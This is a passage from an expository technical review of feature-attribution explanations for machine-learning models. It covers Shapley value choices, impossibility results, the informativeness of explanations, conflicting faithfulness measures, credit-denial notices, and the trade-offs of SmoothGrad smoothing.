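The conditional values give half the credit to x₂, which the model does not use. Knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1, so v rises from 0.5 to 1 when x₂ joins first. This means x₂ is a dummy in the model but not in the game. All three rows satisfy Shapley's axioms, and each is the unique Shapley value of its own game. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that uniqueness is a weak reason to use Shapley values, because there are so many versions and their results differ so much.

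They found the same problem in practice when they trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional values still gave credit to the other seven. They also found that conditional values computed directly from the training data can fail to distinguish between features. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, no other patient matches on any feature, so every feature gets the same attribution. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but someone has to decide how close the values must be.

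When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined it with conditional expectations but approximated these by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional values.

#### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" because only features that the model uses receive credit, while conditional values are "true to the data" because features that carry the same information share credit.

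Their first experiment used a linear model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the model's score changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms that these values identify what the model uses, but it is weak evidence about recourse, since applicants cannot set features such as their age to the average.

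In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to discover something about the world. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But with a less sparse model, interventional values also spread credit across correlated genes, so changing the model can be an alternative to changing the value function.

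Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, the conditional values gave it credit because it correlates with features the model did use. They suggest that this could help reveal bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi see the same behaviour as a danger, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the forbidden feature. Both points are correct. The conditional value shows that a feature is informative about the output, but an auditor needs a different measure to find out whether the model uses that feature.

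Interventional values also have a drawback, because being true to the model includes being true to its behaviour on inputs that never occur. In the example with two identical features, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every input in the data. But their interventional values are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) respectively, because the models differ on the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

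*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise by restating the axioms for the model and the data distribution together. A feature then has to get zero only if neither depends on it. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while Günther and colleagues describe the interventional version as widely used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial.

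#### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline instead of a value function. The method scales each pixel's attribution by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black baseline image gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the model is recognising a blackbird. Researchers have tried averaging the results from a black and a white baseline, or using training images as baselines, but the axioms give no reason to prefer any of these choices.

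Being able to choose the baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, so the attribution is divided only among features the applicant can change.

### What can a user infer from an attribution?

Suppose a loan model's score depends only on income, and an applicant learns that their income has an attribution of 1. The applicant might conclude that a little more income would raise the score. Consider three possible models, each with an output of 0 at the baseline income of 0 and an output of 1 at the applicant's income of 2:

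- The first is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat around 2.
- The second is x/2, which is still rising at 2.
- The third rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 2.

Because income is the only feature, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for all three models. But a small increase in income would leave the score unchanged under the first model, raise it under the second and lower it under the third. This applicant needs to know that effect, and the gradients of 0, 0.5 and −1 describe it. The first model is the flat function on which the gradient failed the sensitivity axiom. Its zero gradient poorly explains how the score went from 0 to 1, but correctly describes the effect of a small raise.

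Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They consider a user who sees the attributions for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of the model nearby, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with this feature". Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Their version of linearity covers models that are sums of one-feature functions, and requires each feature to get what its own function would get alone.
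- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model may be any member of a rich class, which can combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units form such a class, if they are reasonably large.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than random guessing. For example, if a rule has at least an 80% chance of recognising any rising model, its guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model is at most 20%. A user could do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

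The proof generalises the example of the three incomes. Whatever a model does near the input, we can change its behaviour further away until its average output over the baseline reaches a chosen level. Completeness makes the attribution depend on that average, so the attribution can take any value. A model whose output rises near the input and one whose output falls there can therefore receive identical attributions.

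The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so attributions could still usually be right about the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

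They also trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They varied one feature of an input by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) could do better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to guessing.

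Such inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. In general, a value close to zero does not support that conclusion.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem as showing that the two properties are incompatible, but it is about what a user can learn from methods like these. Other lists of axioms do contain contradictions.

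#### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then testing it directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, someone with access to the model can copy the application, change only the income, and run the model on the copies. In the example above, trying incomes of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 is enough to tell the three models apart. The gradient is also reliable if the user only cares about sufficiently small changes.

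Repeated querying also has limits. Queries spaced too widely would miss the small ripple in the model from the first section. To rule out such behaviour, a user has to query very densely or know how quickly the output can change. The number of queries needed grows rapidly with the number of features changing together. The user also needs access to the model, which loan applicants rarely have.

### When is an explanation informative?

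Bilodeau and colleagues look at whether a user can answer one particular question. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues apply a much weaker test, which is whether the user can learn anything about the model's other predictions from an explanation.

The definition of a non-trivial explanation starts with the class of models that are consistent with what the user already knows. After seeing the prediction for one input, the user can rule out every model that would have predicted something else. After seeing the explanation, the user can also rule out every model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that the prediction did not.

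Being informative is a stronger requirement. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, there is a nonzero probability that the remaining models can no longer produce at least one pattern of predictions that was possible before. A method is informative for a class of models if, once the sample is large enough, its explanations are informative for every model in the class and almost every input.

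The gradient of a decision tree shows the difference between the two definitions. A tree's output is constant except at its cuts, where it jumps, so the gradient is almost always zero. A gradient of zero is non-trivial because it rules out trees with a cut exactly at the input. But trees without a cut there can still produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before, so the gradient is uninformative.

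Günther and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of explanation: gradients, interventional SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30 and debts below 5", together with its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient; all polynomials | functions with limits on both the size of the gradient and how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
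| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor | trees of any depth, if the precision is strictly between 0 and 100% | trees with a depth limit; trees of any depth, if the precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | trees with a depth limit; functions with a known limit on how fast the output changes, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
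| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | none of the classes above | trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

The negative results all rely on the fact that a sufficiently flexible model can match the explanation by changing its behaviour in a tiny region, which a finite random sample will almost certainly miss. The exceptions are explanations that describe a whole region. A perfect anchor, for instance, gives the decision for every case that satisfies its rule. The nearest counterfactual shows that no closer input gets a different decision, but in practice the algorithms that look for counterfactuals use heuristic searches, which cannot guarantee finding the nearest one.

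The result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising because SHAP seems ideally suited to such models. Each feature's SHAP value is exactly its tree's contribution minus that tree's average contribution. These values are correct, but if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, knowing a feature's contribution at one value doesn't help predict its contribution at the next.

Günther and colleagues also studied a case in which two features are always equal, as in the earlier example with x₁ and x₂. They used a class of functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Interventional SHAP values are informative about these functions if the data cover the whole grid. They become uninformative if the data lie only on the diagonal and the functions average zero, because a function's off-diagonal values can then be set to produce the required attributions without changing any prediction on real data.

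If one explanation of a given kind is uninformative for a class, any finite number of them is also uninformative. For anchors, this result has the technical condition that they must not overlap.

These findings are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that the gradient can be reliable, because it is reliable only for very small changes to the input. How small depends on the model, and a random sample will almost never include an input that close. Someone who asks about a tiny change can therefore use the gradient even when it provides no information about other applicants.

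The definition is also demanding, because it counts a model as ruled out only if the explanation makes that model impossible, not just unlikely. Training does not pick models at random from all those a network could represent, so an explanation that is uninformative in this sense may still be good evidence in practice. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, and are more concerned about legal or safety-critical uses, where people expect reliable conclusions. Their proofs cover only tabular data. They also stress that an informative explanation may still be useless in practice, because it might rule out very little.

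Their remedy is to give the user more information about the model along with the explanation. With a decision tree, the provider could report its depth. This is harder with a ReLU network, because its gradient can jump between values, so there may be no limit on how fast it changes. But Günther and colleagues show that the gradient also becomes informative if the user knows only that it is stable in a region around the input.

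## Why do measures of faithfulness disagree?

Researchers check explanations against axioms and also score them with measures of faithfulness. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so which explanation counts as more faithful can depend on the measure, even before researchers weigh faithfulness against stability or simplicity.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

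DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales. A rationale is a set of input features, such as words in a text, that an explanation singles out as the reason for a prediction. Let s be the model's score for the class it predicted, x the input and R the rationale:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score, because the model should make nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the model should lose confidence in that prediction when the rationale is removed.

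Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present. All three are present, so the score is 1.

| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

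As a one-feature rationale, {A} is better than {C} by sufficiency but worse by comprehensiveness. A produces most of the score by itself, but it isn't necessary because B can take its place. Allowing two features doesn't remove the conflict, since {A, C} is better than {A, B} by sufficiency but worse by comprehensiveness. Only the full set {A, B, C} is best on both measures, but it doesn't single out any of the features.

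The same thing happens with real models. DeYoung and colleagues used seven text datasets to test methods that score every word, and averaged each measure over rationales of five lengths. On five of the datasets, gradients did better than attention weights on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency. The measures do not always conflict, since LIME came first on both for six of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

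### Infidelity

A measure can also test whether an attribution correctly predicts changes in the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as

infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Here φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input. The product φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution score by its change and adds the results, giving the change in output that the attribution predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

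The user has to choose the perturbations, and this choice can reverse the ranking. In the example above, let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent. One attribution for (A, B, C) is (0, 0, 0.4), which gives each feature the drop in score from removing it alone. Another is the Shapley value, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

| Attribution | Infidelity when removing one feature at a time | Infidelity when removing all three together |
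|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.06 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of perturbation:

- For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is the resulting drop in output, which researchers call occlusion.
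- For moving the whole input to a baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness is best.
- For setting random groups of features to zero, with the right weights on groups of each size, it is the Shapley value.

In the last three cases, the numbers that minimise infidelity must be multiplied by each feature's distance from the baseline to give the familiar attribution. A researcher who chooses the perturbations may therefore also be choosing which method scores best.

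In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features and three attributions, and each attribution is the best of the three on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers their model's score, so the reversals do not depend on features that work against each other.

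### Disagreement between explanation methods

People who use explanations usually encounter a related problem first, when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

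Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. In a separate survey, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

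Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offered a reason for the disagreement. They showed that eight common methods all approximate the model near the input with a simple, usually linear, function, but differ in what counts as near and in how they measure error. Occlusion, LIME and a common version of SHAP switch features on and off. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input up from zero.

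This account fits part of the pattern Krishna and colleagues found. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad but strongly disagreed with Integrated Gradients. On the news articles, the gradient-based methods gave more similar explanations.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. An explanation from this class, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation is badly wrong and building a neighbourhood around it, which may not be one that any user cares about. If the model belongs to the simple class, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Günther and colleagues similarly conjecture that a model can have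 useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple.

Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and checked how little the prediction changed. The methods that did best depended on the type of perturbation. LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added random noise instead.

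Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model exactly when the model is simple enough. The gradient and SmoothGrad recover the weights of a linear model such as the loan score in the first section, but Integrated Gradients does not. They therefore recommend the gradient or SmoothGrad for continuous features, and methods such as LIME and SHAP for features that are only on or off. But this requirement makes sense only if the user wants weights rather than shares of the score. It also doesn't determine the size of the neighbourhood, which they leave to be chosen according to the context.

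Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that a developer can control how much the methods disagree. This makes the choice of method matter less, but two methods can agree and still both be unsuitable for the user's question.

### Testing the measures themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness on one image classifier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They used four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model and marks outlines in the image. One measure replaces the most relevant pixels first. If the attributions are faithful, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. Another measure replaces the least relevant pixels first, in which case confidence should fall slowly.

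The two measures gave opposite rankings. The edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, apparently because it gives low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, which contain little information that the classifier needs. The choice of replacement colour also mattered. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best with the average colour, and SHAP scored best with random colours.

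Rankings of the methods also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over thousands of images may therefore poorly predict which method is most faithful for the next one. Tomsett and colleagues stress that testing a single model can show only that such measures *can* be inconsistent, not how often they are.

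Developers can also manipulate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, because these depend on how the model treats texts with words missing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that inflates both scores. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the model's performance on the task. It also raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65.

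*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) extends this kind of testing to chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, and argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks. Shanklin and colleagues quote two papers from 2025 that are more pessimistic. One concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and the other questioned whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for models that process graphs.

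### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness as a combination of three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the model is run. The assessment rule determines which responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them are:

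| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations of the input | squared gap between the predicted and actual change in score; smaller is better | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features set to a baseline | drop in score, paired with the group's total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | drop in score; larger is better | only one comparison |
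| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | drop in score; smaller is better | only one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | random changes to all but the top-ranked features | size of the change in score; smaller is better | average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons the measures might disagree: researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, share a concept but make it precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the second reason explains the differences best. All eight measures check a claim about the model against the model's scores, but they check different claims.

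It is usually unclear which claim an explanation makes. The rationale {A} could mean "A is enough for most of the score", which is true in the example, or "the score depends on A being present", which is false. Whether {A} is faithful depends on which claim is meant.

### A case study of refused credit

If the choice depends on how people will use the explanation, a specific use should help settle it. Shanklin and colleagues tested this on adverse action notices, in which US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

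Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for explaining credit denials that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the denial notice lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure contains an implicit measure of faithfulness.

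They found good reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile.

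The setting did not determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each interacting factor 2 points, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

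Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with A and B in the earlier example. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The rules do not specify which approach to use, since a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues left the assessment and aggregation rules for future work.

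### Is the concept defective or incomplete?

The disagreements could mean that the concept of faithfulness is defective, because the term refers to no single property, or that it is incomplete and becomes definite once someone specifies what the explanation will be used for.

The example with A, B and C favours the second reading. We know everything about that model and both measurements are correct, so better measurement could not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree. Sufficiency is useful for finding out what would be enough to keep most of the model's score, and comprehensiveness for finding out what the score depends on.

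The case for incompleteness has two weaknesses. First, Shanklin and colleagues considered only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, and these unsurprisingly share a standard of accuracy. They acknowledge that a rival concept might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. Second, their case study settled which reference profile to use but not how to treat interactions, so it shows that a use can narrow the choice of measure but not that it always leaves only one.

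Incompleteness does not excuse every measure. If an edge detector can score well on a measure, or a developer can raise the score for random words, a high score is poor evidence that an explanation describes the model, whatever its use. Some of the disagreement that Tomsett and colleagues found may also come from artefacts of replacing pixels, which better procedures could reduce.

For these reasons, a result about "faithfulness" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure and perturbations were used. For example, an experiment that uses infidelity might find that faithfulness conflicts with another property under one kind of perturbation but not under another.

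## Does smoothing an explanation make it less faithful?

Smoothing usually moves an explanation away from the model's exact gradient, but it can make the explanation better at predicting how the output responds to larger changes. Studies that define faithfulness as closeness to the gradient therefore find that smoothing reduces it. A study that measured faithfulness by infidelity instead found that a moderate amount of smoothing improved both faithfulness and stability.

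### Why raw gradients look noisy

The gradient of an image classifier has one value for each pixel, so researchers can draw it as a picture. The picture often looks like static scattered over the object and the background. Many of these classifiers use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when their input rises past zero. In a network with many of these units, the gradient stays constant within a small region of inputs and can jump at the region's edge. A change to the image too small to see may cross many of these edges.

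In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) question whether the grain in gradient pictures is noise. Calculating a gradient involves no randomness, so repeating the calculation gives the same picture. They argue that the grain comes from sharp changes in the function the network computes, which sometimes depends on individual pixels.

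Taking a gradient exaggerates such changes. The wave A sin(ωx) has height A, but its slope reaches Aω, so quick ripples dominate the gradient even if they barely affect the output. In the loan model from the first section, 2a − b + 0.1 sin(100a), the ripple changes the score by at most 0.1 but changes the slope in a by up to 10.

### How SmoothGrad averages gradients

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

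SmoothGrad(x) = (1/S) × Σₛ ∇f(x + zₛ)

Here S is the number of noisy copies, and each zₛ is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As S grows, the result approaches the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy versions of x.

In the loan model, averaging multiplies the ripple's part of the slope by exp(−(100σ)²/2). With σ = 0.03, the amplitude of that part falls from 10 to about 0.11. The three nearly identical applicants, whose slopes were 1.8, 12 and −8, now have slopes of about 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9.

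These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies, each average would typically be off by about 1, because the individual slopes range from −8 to 12. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) gives 10 to 50 as the typical number of copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) reports tests in which SmoothGrad's stability stopped improving at around 200 copies, and it was more stable than a variant of LIME.

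### Smooth across inputs or across features?

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over nearby inputs, not over neighbouring pixels. Suppose a model detects an edge by computing 5p − 5q, where p and q are the brightness of two adjacent pixels. The gradient is (5, −5) for every image, so it is stable across inputs and SmoothGrad leaves it unchanged. But it is not smooth across features, because the adjacent pixels get opposite values. Blurring the gradient across the two pixels could turn both values into 0, which would hide the model's response to the contrast between them.

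Tadesse and colleagues conclude from two example images that SmoothGrad improves stability across inputs but not smoothness across features. Mehrpanah and colleagues found more mixed results when they measured graininess, as the average spatial frequency of the explanation, over 1,000 images. SmoothGrad reduced graininess by about a quarter for a simple convolutional ReLU network, by 6% for ResNet-50, a larger network, and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. SmoothGrad can therefore make an explanation less grainy by averaging out differences between adjacent pixels that fluctuate across nearby inputs, but it cannot remove differences that persist across those inputs, as in the edge detector.

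### The trade-off for two inputs

The example of two applicants in the first section is one case of a general formula. For two similar inputs and one feature, with gradients g₁ and g₂ and explanations e₁ and e₂, we minimise

(e₁ − g₁)² + (e₂ − g₂)² + k(e₁ − e₂)²

where k is the weight on stability. Setting the derivatives with respect to e₁ and e₂ to zero gives two equations:

e₁ − g₁ + k(e₁ − e₂) = 0

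e₂ − g₂ − k(e₁ − e₂) = 0

Adding them shows that e₁ + e₂ = g₁ + g₂, so smoothing leaves the average unchanged. Subtracting the second from the first gives

e₁ − e₂ = (g₁ − g₂) / (1 + 2k)

The gap between the explanations therefore shrinks as k grows. For g₁ = 3 and g₂ = −1, the results are:

| k | e₁ | e₂ | Gap between explanations | Total squared distance from the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
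| 0 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/3 | −1/3 | 8/3 | 8/9 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 32/9 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

At k = 1, the second explanation has the wrong sign. A slight increase in the feature would lower the output for the second input, but the explanation suggests that the output would rise. The sign is wrong for any k above 1/2.

Smoothing reduces faithfulness only slightly at first, because the loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. Halving the gap produces a loss of 2, while removing it entirely produces a loss of 8. But whenever the two gradients differ, any reduction in the gap loses some faithfulness, because the formula measures faithfulness against the gradient.

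### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues extend this calculation to many inputs, many features and more properties. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), looks for the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = Σᵢ λᵢ × Lᵢ

Each Lᵢ measures how far the explanations fall short on one property, and the user sets its weight λᵢ. If wₙ is the list of attributions for input xₙ, the main losses are:

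| Property | Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² | distance from the gradient |
| Robustness (input stability) | Σₙ,ₘ s(xₙ, xₘ) ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² | different explanations for similar inputs |
| Smoothness across features | Σₙ Σ_c,d t(c, d) (wₙ,c − wₙ,d)² | different attributions for similar features |
| Complexity | Σₙ ‖wₙ‖₁ | the total size of the attributions, ignoring signs |

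The numbers s and t define how similar two inputs or two features are. A user can also replace the faithfulness loss with the function-matching measure from the first section, or penalise the largest difference between explanations instead of the weighted sum.

If the user knows all the inputs in advance, standard optimisation methods can find the best explanations. If inputs arrive one at a time, POE needs a rule that will also give consistent explanations for inputs it has not seen. Tadesse and colleagues show that, for the first three losses, Gaussian process regression can find such a rule by fitting a smooth function to the gradients at a set of reference inputs. In tests that included ResNet-50, its total loss approached that of standard optimisation as the number of reference inputs grew.

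#### Comparison with other methods

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE on polynomial, periodic and exponential functions. They used SmoothGrad and LIME with various neighbourhood sizes. AGG takes a weighted average of existing explanations, here three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME. MOFAE generates a collection of explanations with different trade-offs, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies explanations and selects among them.

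POE covered the full range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. AGG was limited by the six components it combined. MOFAE missed parts of the range, and users could not choose which balance it aimed for. When there were only a few features, POE was also much faster than AGG and MOFAE, which took more than 30 seconds for each setting. Tadesse and colleagues say that POE can be slow on larger problems.

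POE's lead is unsurprising, since the comparison scored every method on the losses that POE minimises. The more informative finding is that SmoothGrad sometimes failed to trade faithfulness for stability at all. Two of the test functions show why:

- **Cubic:** the gradient of x³ is 3x², and SmoothGrad gives 3x² + 3σ². Every explanation moves up by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same and only faithfulness suffers.
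- **Exponential:** the gradient of eˣ is eˣ, and SmoothGrad multiplies it by exp(σ²/2). With σ = 1, every explanation becomes 65% larger, and so does every gap. Both faithfulness and stability get worse.

SmoothGrad works on the loan model because the ripple goes up and down many times within the neighbourhood and cancels out. When the slope changes steadily in one direction, there is nothing to cancel. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to SmoothGrad because the robustness loss weighted all pairs of inputs equally, however far apart they were, while SmoothGrad aims only to make explanations similar for nearby inputs.

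### When smoothing improves faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues measured faithfulness by infidelity, the difference between the output changes that an attribution predicts and the actual changes. In general, the gradient minimises infidelity only for very small changes to the input.

Smoothing a gradient can make it better at predicting the effect of a large change in an input. One example is a function of a and b whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect. But raising b by 4, to 15.9, raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase of 2.

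Yeh and colleagues then tested SmoothGrad on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, measuring infidelity by replacing the whole image with a noisy black one. SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its instability from 0.86 to 0.23. An attribution designed to minimise this version of infidelity scored 0.51, so the smoothed gradient was still far from the best possible.

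They also increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. Instability fell throughout, but infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. Some smoothing therefore improved both properties, but past a certain radius, more smoothing made the explanations more stable and less faithful. In the extreme case, a constant explanation is perfectly stable but gives no information about the particular input.

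On other datasets, Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input and measured infidelity by removing square patches of the image. SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but left instability unchanged at 1.15. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it halved instability but reduced infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. Each figure is an average over only 50 images.

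In a small test, 16 people used explanations to guess whether a classifier was relying on a picture or its caption. Explanations with lower infidelity generally helped them more, but SmoothGrad raised their accuracy only slightly, from 47% with the gradient to 50%. Their accuracy was 88% with an explanation that minimised infidelity for this task.

#### Conditions for an improvement

Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed explanation has lower infidelity than the original explanation has on average over nearby inputs, if two quantities are small enough. The first is small when the model responds to a change in much the same way at nearby inputs, but the explanation's predictions of that response vary a lot. The second is small when the explanation's errors at those inputs cancel out. Both descriptions fit the rippled loan model for large changes in income.

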